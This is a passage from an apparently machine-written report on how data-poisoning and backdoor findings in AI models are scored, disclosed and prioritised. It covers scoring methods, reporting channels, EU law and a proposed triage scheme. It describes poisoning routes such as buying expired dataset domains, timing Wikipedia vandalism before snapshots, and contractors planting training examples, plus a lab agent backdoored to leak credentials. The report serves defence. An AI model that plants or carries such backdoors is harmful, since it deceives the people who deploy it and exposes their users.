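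High agreement among the experts doesn't show that their opinion was right. That opinion seems to underestimate the attacker's chances in the contractor case, because write access comes with the job. In the web case, the assumption that write access is hard to get is misleading, because the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's files. The scale's attribute for access to training data doesn't distinguish a blog commenter from an engineer.

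The choice of attacks also lowered the score. All eight poisoning techniques on the list use the target model or a substitute to calculate the poison, and half require perfect knowledge of the target's pipeline. The trigger attacks of Souly and colleagues need no such calculation, so a list drawn up today would probably include easier attacks, which would score higher.

Bitton and colleagues handle access better in another part of the same work, which extends MulVAL, a program that maps how an intruder could move through a network. An analyst describes which machines store the training data and which jobs process it, and the program finds the sequences of steps an attacker could take to reach them. It can show, for example, that breaking into an ordinary office server would let someone alter the data. The extension is most useful for break-ins and insider attacks, since a crawler can collect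 a poisoned web page without anyone intruding on the network.

The later method, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), ranks attacks for one system and one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. A language model rewords a questionnaire to suit the system, and the system's owner fills it in. One question is specifically about backdoors: how bad it would be if a predefined trigger made the model give wrong outputs. FRAME then calculates the rest automatically.

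Each attack has a set of feasibility factors, scored from 0 to 1. One is the attacker's ability to alter or add training data. FRAME multiplies the factors to get a feasibility *F*, then compresses the result:

*N* = (log(*F* + *ε*) − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here *ε* is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks on the list. The remaining steps are:

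likelihood = *N* × success rate

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact

FRAME calculates separate likelihoods for digital and physical attacks and then combines them, but the formulas above are enough for a purely digital attack. The success rates come from published experiments on similar systems.

Changing *ε*, a constant that is supposed to prevent a calculation error, can raise the risk score by half. Suppose a stranger's ability to poison a training set scores 0.01, every other factor scores 1, the success rate is 90% and the impact is 0.8. The easiest attack on the list has a feasibility of 1, and another is impossible. With *ε* = 0.0001, *N* is about 0.5 and the risk is 3.6. With *ε* = 0.00000001, *N* is about 0.75 and the risk is 5.4. The attack with the lowest feasibility always gets a likelihood of zero, even if it is merely difficult, so if that attack is poisoning, its impact doesn't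 affect its risk score.

The impact formula seems to contain a misprint. Shapira and colleagues write that impact increases with the number and severity of the harms, but their formula multiplies together (1 − severity) for each harm, which gives the most harmful attacks the lowest scores. They probably meant to subtract that product from 1.

The published experiments are another source of error. Shapira and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract results from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the publications concern computer vision, so there is less evidence for other systems. The records include the type of model, the attacker's knowledge and the success rate, but apparently not how much of the data was poisoned, so an experiment that poisoned 10% could count the same as one that poisoned 0.01%.

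The team tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. They asked people who worked on each system whether the top five attacks were its most significant risks, and these people consistently agreed with the rankings. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed each case together and rated the overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average.

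These results are encouraging, but the tests were not very demanding. The experts saw FRAME's rankings before judging them, and approving a plausible list is easier than producing the same list independently. They also rated the rankings as a group, so, unlike in the 2021 study, there is no measure of how much they disagreed. The owners judged results based partly on their own answers.

The paper's most detailed example is a system that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, where the attacker is someone who can post reviews. The top two attacks, with scores of 5.98 and 5.59, both involve writing reviews that fool the finished model. The others in the top five slow the model down or copy it, so none of the five is a poisoning attack. But if the site later retrains the model on posted reviews, the same attacker could also poison its training data. A low rank for poisoning would be right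 only if the site doesn't retrain on these reviews or checks them carefully first.

### Training data at the top

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) divided generative AI systems into components, from training data to user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. In sharp contrast to the 2021 experts, they judged that vulnerabilities associated with training data present the greatest overall risk of any component, because poisoned or unverified data can introduce a lasting weakness that spreads to many deployments.

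RAND's public summary gives this ranking without explaining how the team produced it. The team may have used a scoring formula, a panel of experts or its own judgement. Until readers know which, they can treat the ranking only as informed opinion, not as a measurement. It also ranks whole components, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular poisoning finding is urgent.

The two results can be reconciled. The 2021 experts gave most weight to what an attacker needs, and poisoning seemed to require a lot. Alhajjar and colleagues justify their ranking by what happens after poisoning succeeds. An attack can be hard to carry out and still do lasting damage, and a single rank doesn't show whether the rater was judging difficulty or damage.

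The RAND study discusses repair more than the scoring methods do. It finds that many AI vulnerabilities are only partly patchable, because they follow from how models learn and can persist from one version to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend managing these as structural risks, with checks on where data came from, limits on what systems may do and continuous monitoring. They also call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities.

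### Inputs that are missing

| Method | What the rater supplies | How the answers combine | Result for poisoning | Does access count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC draft | Exploitation, agent's autonomy, systemic impact | Table of 27 combinations | Any outcome, depending on the deployment | No |
| Microsoft | Who is affected, ease of exploitation | Two fixed levels, then judgement | Critical or Low | Only through ease of exploitation |
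| Bugcrowd, version 1.12 | Type of flaw | Fixed priority | P1 | No |
| OWASP, version 0.8 | CVSS 4.0 score, ten agent factors, exploit evidence, safeguards | Formula | Depends on the agent, usually well above the base score | Only through the CVSS score |
| Bitton and colleagues | Attacker's access and knowledge, complexity, impact, performance | Weighted average | Relatively low | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Questionnaire about one system and one attacker | Feasibility × success rate × impact | Depends on the system and attacker | Yes |
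| Alhajjar and colleagues | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | Training data is the riskiest component | Not stated in the summary |

None of the six methods with a published procedure appears to have a field for the poison count, the poisoning rate, the size of the largest model on which researchers tested the attack, the cost of retraining, or the number of copies and derived models in circulation. OWASP's safeguards multiplier is the closest to a repair field, but it describes protections around an agent and doesn't record whether anyone can remove the backdoor.

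The inclusion probability is missing too, although an owner using FRAME might account for it by basing the score for altering training data on a measured probability instead of a guess. Because of FRAME's logarithm, a tenfold drop in the chance of inclusion would then lower the final risk by much less than tenfold.

Suppose two findings are identical except that one attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the other needs 250,000. Both would be P1 in Bugcrowd's 2023 taxonomy and get the same outcome from the CERT/CC draft. With the other methods, the second finding would rate lower only if the rater decided that needing more documents made the attack harder, and none of these methods gives a threshold for that.

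## How training-time findings have been reported and handled

Someone has to receive a finding before anyone can rate it. A person who finds a flaw in ordinary software reports it to the supplier. A poisoning finding may concern a list of images that a research group published years ago, a web crawl that many companies train on, or a training run that no outsider can see, so the finder has to work out who could fix the problem and whether they would accept the report.

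### Seven companies out of 264

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that build substantial AI products handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, and through search engines.

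Ninety-six of the companies in the sample, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About a quarter of these published something about their security practices, which leaves 27% of the sample with neither. Another 40% of the sample paid rewards for valid reports, 16% took reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Six policies accepted reports of data poisoning and one excluded them. Piao and colleagues count poisoning among the types of flaw that companies consistently accept, since more than 80% of the policies that mention it treat it as eligible, but only seven policies mention it. Someone who finds a weakness in the training data of any of the other 257 companies has to guess how the company will react.

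A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two bug bounty platforms, have also added OWASP's ten main risks for language models to their lists of flaw types. A finder can therefore file an AI report with any of the 49 companies whose policies don't cover AI, but won't know whether it is in scope.

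Companies close to the training pipeline were often the hardest to contact. Among those that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of model providers. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to access than a public chatbot. That may be true of break-ins, but an attacker who has poisoned a public dataset doesn't need access to the platform, because a customer will load the dataset into it.

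The reasons companies give for rejecting AI reports could also rule out many poisoning findings. Eight companies exclude findings without a demonstrable impact, five exclude behaviour that nobody can reproduce reliably, and two exclude problems they can't patch directly. A company may have to repeat a training run to reproduce a poisoning result. The finder would have to poison the company's real model to demonstrate the impact on it, and some policies forbid any test that could harm the company's language models. The finder can run a simulation instead, as Graf and colleagues did with their blog comments, but the company can then reply that its own filters would have removed the poison, which an outsider can't easily refute.

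Finders also risk legal trouble. Among the policies that mention AI, 67% offer some protection from legal action to people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of those that don't. Even a finder with that protection could face legal action for planting text on other people's websites, since the AI company can't give permission on the owners' behalf.

*Securing AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that disclosures of machine learning flaws include working exploits more often. Defenders can usually tell whether ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, but this seems less true of machine learning systems, which are more likely to be tailored to their users. CSET also criticises existing exploits for ignoring practical obstacles such as gaining access. Both points are fair, but providing a working exploit is much easier in the hub case,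 where the finder can hand over the file, than in the web case, where a full demonstration means tampering with other people's sites and waiting for a crawler.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty priced AI flaws like any others, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. But these figures cover AI flaws in general, and a bounty hunter who can find a prompt injection in an afternoon has little reason to spend weeks on a training pipeline for the same reward.

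Policies have tended to lag behind research. The first academic attack that copied a model by querying it appeared in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies were adding AI terms quickly when Piao and colleagues stopped tracking policy changes in August 2025, so coverage of poisoning has probably improved since.

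### One form and many recipients

If outsiders can plant text in a public crawl, every developer that trains on it may be exposed, and telling one developer doesn't protect the others. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes two common outcomes for AI flaws in general: finders either email the developer privately and never see the report again, or shame the developer on social media. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) likewise describes harm reporting in AI as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing flaws in models.

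Reporting a vulnerability to several companies doesn't guarantee a response or a fix either. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of various commercial language systems that a single imperceptible change to the text could mislead their models. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified flaws and harms in incompatible ways. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, but there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

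Of the systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accepted anonymous reports. Anonymity matters in the contractor case because the person most likely to know that an employer never checks its workers' examples is another worker, who may lose their job for reporting it.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the finder answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and the finder is directed to the right authorities instead. Otherwise, the finder sees only the questions that fit their earlier answers. Finders must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

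The form then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it personally, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients.

CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, these reports go into VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosures. CERT/CC staff review them with the university's AI incident response team, look for other products with the same weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. CERT/CC can also issue CVE IDs and public notes, so a report submitted on FLARE-AI could enter the ordinary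 vulnerability system.

This should help most when the finder knows which product has the flaw. In the hub case, the altered model has a name and a page, and Hugging Face helped design the form. In the web case, the finder may be able to list the poisoned pages but not the models trained on them, because few developers publish that information. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

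The reporting form draws on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped remove confusing terms. These trials don't show whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to later studies.

### CERT/CC's first lessons

In August 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, started a team to respond to AI security incidents, mainly in systems used for defence and national security. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons at the 2024 RSA security conference. Infosecurity Magazine lists these lessons in *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

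Their most general lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They considered existing security processes mature enough to build on, although McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change. They also found that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, that complexity makes incidents harder to triage and diagnose, and that the tools for identifying vulnerabilities "aren't there yet".

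These lessons suit the administrative side of handling a poisoning report better than the diagnosis. A team can use its normal procedures to log the report, contact the people affected and agree on a publication date, but it will struggle to identify the cause. A chatbot's suspicious answer could come from the user's prompt, a web page the chatbot has just read, a bug in the surrounding software or something in the weights, and the TrojAI results suggest that the last of these is very hard to confirm. The lessons were also one team's judgement after about half a year of work, so they are only a reasonable starting point.

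Written procedures have begun to appear. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data, along with playbooks for prompt injection and attacks on an agent's memory. Such a playbook is written for the organisation that controls the data. When the data comes from the web, that organisation is rarely the one whose customers are harmed.

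CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes coordinated disclosure as a loop of two questions, how to act on what one knows and whom to inform next, which ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to inform. For VU#425163, the note on gradient descent, CERT/CC found no useful answer to whom to tell. Another paper from the people who first described the algorithm wouldn't repair any product. The developers who use it could act, but outsiders can't tell which products contain a model trained that way. CERT/CC concludes that some AI problems may not suit a process in which the supplier is best placed to fix the flaw.

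CERT/CC was still revising the note in June 2020, three months after publishing it. The note displays a base score of 0 because its severity fields are blank, whereas Spring and colleagues calculated a score of 10.0. A program that collected only the displayed score would rank the problem as harmless.

The guide also describes a dispute from 2004, when CERT/CC advised people to switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one. Many thought this went too far, and CERT/CC asks how people would take similar advice about a phone, a car or a bank today. In the hub case, the equivalent advice is to use a different model. Someone who downloaded the file last week can switch in minutes, but a company that has spent months fine-tuning and testing it will want strong evidence first.

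### Ten image datasets and a download tool

The best-documented case involves image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where an attacker could buy expired domains and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues chose captions in LAION-400M whose image domains were for sale for a total of $1,000, and replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in the way they wanted 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

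Carlini et al. told the maintainers of all ten datasets studied in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", and six of the datasets added image hashes as a result. Of the other four, PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, COYO-700M had looser ones, and VGG Face had none.

Publishing hashes helps only if the download software checks them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, and found that only one script per dataset checked hashes. They therefore wrote a checking option for img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought, and stored backup copies of the hashes online. This was a good use of effort because one change to a shared tool could protect users of many datasets.

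A hash can reveal that an image has been replaced only if it is computed from the image itself. One release of the LAION data included hashes of each web address and caption, but not of the image. An attacker who bought the domain could have served any picture, and the hashes would still have matched.

The time between discovery and repair is hard to determine. In August 2022, the researchers checked which domains were for sale, and the revised paper that reports the new hashes also contains prices from July 2023. The six datasets may have added their hashes on quite different dates.

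The paper reports no CVE ID or severity score. Its finding fits the CVE Program's current rules better than most because the datasets are public, the weakness is specific, and a fix exists. Someone could have assigned an ID to versions of the download tool that couldn't check hashes, but a scanner that read the version number could detect only whether a user's copy supported hash checking, not whether the user had turned it on.

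The repair also didn't reach everyone who uses the data. People rarely download the largest LAION collections whole, and instead use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics. They benefit only if the subsets' maintainers copy the hashes too. Newer datasets still came out without hashes after the flaw was published.

Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for malicious domain purchases and found none. They found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M, on 4.2 million domains, had changed since its release, but they inspected only a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. An attacker who altered a few hundred images on one small domain could easily have escaped the search, so the result makes a large attack unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

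### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

Carlini and colleagues also reported a weakness in the way Wikipedia produces the copies that developers train on. Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, in order of article ID number. The researchers could use the timing of earlier copies to predict when most articles would be copied, to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore vandalise a page just before it was copied, leaving volunteers little time to revert the change.

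They suggested two remedies to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site. One is to copy the articles in random order. If the whole process takes *T* hours and volunteers need *Δ* hours on average to catch a bad edit, the share of articles protected is roughly:

1 − *Δ*/*T* = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order, though this protects fewer of them if the attacker keeps restoring the bad edits from new accounts. Another is to make the copy, wait a day, and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Based on past reversion times, waiting five minutes would catch about half of bad edits, and waiting a day would catch about 90%. Both remedies work less well on articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators, which a careful attacker would target.

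Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The paper does not report any change to the snapshots, and it describes no CVE ID, score or actual attack. Even a perfect fix would leave the older snapshots unchanged, along with any vandalism in them, and anyone could still train on them.

### Model files that run code

Flaws in the software that loads models have been received very differently. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, let a model's author include arbitrary code in a component called a Lambda layer, and anyone who loaded the file could end up running it. According to *Hacking the AI*, people had known about this for years, and the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, warned that models are programs and that nobody should load them from untrusted sources. For a long time the project treated the behaviour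 as a feature.

CERT/CC and its partners eventually pressed for a formal advisory. In April 2024 the behaviour was assigned CVE-2024-3660, with a CVSS score of 9.8 (Critical). The danger to users was not new, but people outside the project had stopped accepting the maintainers' view of what the software was supposed to do.

A similar flaw turned up in 2026 in MLflow, a tool for tracking and packaging models. MLflow uses a settings file inside the model package to determine which code to import, and it did not check that choice against a list of safe ones. A malicious package could therefore run code on the machine that loaded it. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published the flaw with a CVE ID among the September findings in its *AI Security Advisory* list, as it would for a flaw in any other program.

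Attackers have also used this kind of route to compromise Ultralytics, a computer vision package, so that it installed cryptocurrency miners on its users' machines. Developers of several other projects raised the alarm in public discussions. Mining uses a lot of computing power, which victims could notice, but a backdoored model uses no more than a clean one.

None of these three cases involved changing what a model had learned, so they serve only as a contrast. All three can reach users by the same route as the hub case, but a repository can confirm a report of hidden code by reading the file. If the report is about hidden behaviour in the weights, the repository may have only the finder's claim and a trigger to test.

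### Four records compared

| | Image datasets | Wikipedia snapshots | Gradient descent note | Keras model files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Training-time | Training-time | Attack on finished models | Code hidden in a model file |
| Who received the finding | Maintainers of ten datasets | Researchers at Wikimedia | The public, but no supplier | Already public; CERT/CC pressed for an advisory |
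| What changed | Six datasets added hashes, and a download tool can check them | Wikimedia acknowledged the flaw; no repair reported | General advice only | The project's "feature" became a recorded vulnerability |
| Time taken | Domains checked in 2022; hashes in place by the revised paper | Acknowledged before publication | No repair | Years from first knowledge to CVE ID |
| CVE ID and score | None reported | None reported | No CVE ID; severity fields blank | CVE-2024-3660, 9.8 |
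| Known harm | No sign in the two datasets checked | None reported | A demonstration on a closed road | Attackers have uploaded other model files that run code |

Only two of these cases are training-time vulnerabilities in the strict sense, and the same research team found both. Even if they were a random sample of all such findings, finding no harm in either would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true harm rate as high as 78%. At that rate, the chance of seeing two harmless cases would be 0.22², or about 5%.

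Reported findings are not a random sample. Researchers study systems they can legally examine, which favours public datasets over private pipelines. They are also more likely to publish when an attack works and a remedy is available. Companies that find poison in their own data can quietly delete it, and a successful attacker may never be noticed. Piao and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press coverage, has the same two gaps.

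Two incidents from earlier sections show how such cases can be left out of vulnerability records. Researchers made PoisonGPT as a demonstration, and the CVE Program's rules exclude vulnerabilities that people build deliberately for research. The alleged sabotage by a ByteDance intern took place inside a private training process, which the rules also exclude. An employer is more likely to refer such a case to its lawyers and personnel department than to treat it as a vulnerability that needs a CVE number.

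The record therefore doesn't show how often poisoning happens, how long repairs usually take, or what share of findings lead to harm. The small share of CVE entries that concern AI doesn't show this either. A missing CVE ID is also poor evidence that a finding was minor. The Keras flaw went years without one and then received a severity score of 9.8.

The dataset case shows that maintainers can close a poisoning route with little effort when somebody owns the data and the remedy is a technical check. The Wikipedia case suggests that repair is less certain when it would change how a large volunteer project works, though one example can't establish that. In both cases the people who found the problem also designed the defences, and for the image datasets they wrote the software too. A company that received only a description of the problem might have taken much longer to fix it.

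### Legal duties to report

Most of this reporting has been voluntary. The European Union has begun to require it, but its rules cover only some poisoned models.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and extend to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident that affects the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to a September 2026 headline summary on TechTarget's *Security Operations & Management* page, smaller manufacturers and legacy products face the steepest challenge.

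A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A research paper on poisoning would not trigger the reporting duty, even if its results were alarming. If a carmaker's supplier sold a camera system with a backdoored sign detector and had good evidence that someone was putting stickers on signs to exploit it, the supplier would probably have to report the backdoor, unless EU vehicle safety rules applied instead.

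The duty to report severe incidents may fit poisoning better, because it also covers events capable of harming a product's ability to protect important data or functions. An intruder's tampering with a manufacturer's training data could meet that condition before anyone used the trigger, though the manufacturer would still have to discover the tampering.

It's unclear whether the Act covers model weights published on their own in a public repository, because it defines software as computer code and a file of learned numbers may not qualify. The Act also generally excludes models shared for free outside any commercial activity. So the impostor's upload in the hub case may create no duty under the Act until a manufacturer builds the model into a product.

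Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A backdoor that caused a fatal accident would therefore count as a serious incident, but not if the developer found and removed it before it caused such harm, even if millions of people had been using the model.

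Article 73 of the same Act sets a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as some medical and employment software, normally with a 15-day limit. The original start date was August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements name data poisoning and model poisoning as attacks that developers must take measures against where appropriate, but they don't create a separate duty to report every poisoning attempt.

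In the United States, the corresponding idea is still a plan. Carnegie Mellon University noted in July 2026 that federal initiatives had called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse as part of better coordination in finding, validating and fixing AI vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse could pass a poisoning report to several developers at once, which is necessary in the web case. But the call for one doesn't require a company to disclose that its model has been poisoned.

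A company also can't meet its European duties just by filling in FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance, because it doesn't prepare reports in the form particular regulators require. Some of its recipients have their own channels to the authorities, but a company with a 24-hour deadline would be unwise to rely on those channels.

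## Criteria for deciding which findings to act on first

A company that receives a poisoning report has to decide whether to drop other work for it, and no existing method covers everything the decision depends on. The scheme in this section is this report's own synthesis, though the idea of ending in an action comes from SSVC. Nobody has tried the scheme on a real set of findings, so its thresholds are only starting points.

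One reason for a severity rating to end in an action rather than a score is that scores look more precise than they are. CVSS scores are accurate to within about half a point. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), the guide to version 2 of SSVC, calculates that a flaw scoring 8.9 therefore has about a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. A security team can't act on that split, because it has to either fix the flaw this week or leave it until later.

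The scheme has four possible actions:

- Record: write the finding down, with a date for looking at it again.
- Watch: make someone responsible for following new evidence and running cheap tests.
- Fix in the next training run: close the route before training again. For a company that only downloads models, this means before its next model update.
- Act now: withdraw the model today, or restrict what it can do.

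Recording a finding is closest to the "defer" decision in SSVC. CERT/CC expects many organisations to resolve even deferred flaws in due time, perhaps within 90 days, so recording a finding doesn't mean dismissing it.

### Seven questions

The rater answers these questions in order. Post-training means all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a specific affected pipeline or model? | **Named:** a dataset, pipeline or model file that the organisation owns, trains on or uses. **None:** anything else |
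| 2. What position must the attacker hold? | **Obtainable:** a stranger can get it by posting, paying or taking a data job. **Privileged:** it takes an employee's login or a break-in |
| 3. Is the needed poison count shown at a comparable scale and after post-training? | **Shown:** the attack worked on a model with at least a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the training data, and survived similar post-training. **Not shown:** anything less |
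| 4. Who controls the trigger? | **Reachable:** ordinary use sets off the behaviour, or the attacker can put the trigger where the model will read it. **Out of reach:** only trusted staff can enter it |
| 5. How many people and what authority are exposed? | **High:** the system can cause death or serious, permanent loss without a person's approval. **Medium:** many people rely on its output, or it takes actions that someone can undo. **Low:** people check its output and mistakes are cheap |
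| 6. Can the organisation detect and reverse the change? | **Ready:** it could confirm the problem and switch every copy to a clean version within a week. **Not ready:** anything slower or less certain |
| 7. How strong is the evidence? | **Found:** someone has found poison or a working backdoor in the named target. **Tested:** someone has got test poison through the target pipeline or a close copy. **Inferred:** the evidence comes from other systems |

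The first question is whether the vulnerable component is installed anywhere the security team is responsible for, because if it isn't, the team can stop there. Spring and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on machine learning flaws that a flaw's priority doesn't matter to the team in that case.

The second question has only two answers, although attackers can hold at least five kinds of position. Finer distinctions would take time to establish and wouldn't change the action. In the first version of SSVC, the tree for organisations that run software had 225 combinations of answers but only four outcomes, and Spring and colleagues say in their 2021 guide that analysts were gathering evidence for distinctions that the final decision didn't use.

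The factor of ten in the third question is a judgement and may be too generous, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested became far more reliable in a model less than seven times the size. In the hub case, the attacker trains the model and can measure the result, so the answer is always "shown".

A developer can change the last answer from "inferred" to "tested" by planting known bad samples and checking whether its filters catch them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend these canary tests to find out whether someone has tampered with the filters.

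### From seven answers to one action

If there is no named target, the rater records the finding and can stop. Otherwise the rater groups the answers into two judgements, one about the route and one about the harm. The route is open if the position is obtainable, the quantity is shown and the trigger is reachable. If any of these fails, the route is unproven. The harm is serious if the stakes in question 5 are high, or if they are medium and the organisation is not ready to reverse the change. In all other cases the harm is limited.

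| Evidence | Harm | Route unproven | Route open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Limited | Watch | Watch |
| Inferred | Serious | Watch | Fix in the next training run |
| Tested | Limited | Watch | Fix in the next training run |
| Tested | Serious | Watch | Fix in the next training run |
| Found | Limited | Fix in the next training run | Fix in the next training run |
| Found | Serious | Act now | Act now |

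Once someone has found a backdoor, how hard it was to plant no longer matters in deciding how soon to act. An unreachable trigger doesn't lower the priority either, because the finder may know only one of several triggers, and inputs similar to a trigger can also activate the backdoor.

A high-stakes finding is no less urgent because the change can be reversed. A company that can restore a clean model in a day may still lose a great deal of money before then. Krisper (2021) makes a related point about detection in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, criticising an engineering method that scores a dangerous fault much lower if it is easy to detect, even though the hazard is unchanged.

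With a named target, the other six answers can combine in 144 ways. The 2021 SSVC guide suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big once it has 60 combinations. Grouping the answers reduces the 144 combinations to the 12 in the table. A rater who knows that someone has found the backdoor can skip questions 2 to 4.

### Three cases and a laboratory result

To make the cases comparable, suppose that each one ends in an agent that pays a company's suppliers without anyone's approval.

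- In the web case, a developer pretrains a very large model on crawled pages, and other companies build such agents with it.
- In the hub case, a company already runs the downloaded file in its agent, and a researcher has sent it a working trigger.
- In the contractor case, a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 examples from paid workers. It has never tested whether its reviewers catch bad ones.

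In a laboratory experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to leak credentials after a certain date. No product is known to contain this backdoor.

| | Web case | Hub case | Contractor case | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Named | Named | Named | None |
| Position | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | |
| Quantity | Not shown | Shown | Shown | |
| Trigger | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | |
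| Stakes | High | High | High | |
| Reversal | Not ready | Ready | Ready | |
| Evidence | Inferred | Found | Inferred | |
| Action | Watch | Act now | Fix in the next training run | Record |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

The quantity answer for the web case is based on the 250-document experiment. The largest model in that experiment had 13 billion weights and no post-training, so the result doesn't cover a much larger finished product. The answer for the contractor case is based on work by Pallakonda and colleagues, who planted a similarly complex behaviour in a model half the size, usually with 1,000 or more poisoned examples. One busy worker could write that many. This answer assumes the workers' examples go into the last round of training. If the company did a lot of safety training afterwards, "not shown" would be more accurate.

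The company in the hub case should restore the genuine model, stop automatic payments and check the payments the agent has already made. The employer in the contractor case should plant some test examples and tighten its reviews before its next fine-tuning run. The developer in the web case should measure how much planted text gets through its own filters.

CVSS ranks the laboratory result first and the hub case third, while the ranking here puts the hub case first and the laboratory result last. The laboratory result's score of 8.6 depends on assuming that an outsider can easily reach some company's training data and steal credentials as a result, which a rater could easily assume when there is no actual route to score. The hub case scores below the contractor case because someone has to download the file, but this company has already downloaded it. The base score also stays the same after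 the researcher finds a working trigger.

The hub case comes first because it is the only one with a confirmed backdoor. If the company knew only that attackers could upload backdoored files, the evidence would be "inferred" and the action would be the same as in the contractor case. The same confirmed backdoor in a photo archive's captioning tool would also need only a fix at the next update, because the stakes there are low.

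### Changing one answer

The next table changes one answer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Web case | Hub case | Contractor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Watch | Act now | Fix in the next run |
| The organisation doesn't use the target | Record | Record | Record |
| Position becomes privileged | Watch | Act now | Watch |
| Quantity switches | Fix in the next run | Act now | Watch |
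| Trigger goes out of reach | Watch | Act now | Watch |
| Stakes become low | Watch | Fix in the next run | Watch |
| Reversal switches | Watch | Act now | Fix in the next run |
| Evidence becomes "tested" | Watch | Fix in the next run | Fix in the next run |
| Evidence becomes "found" | Act now | Act now | Act now |

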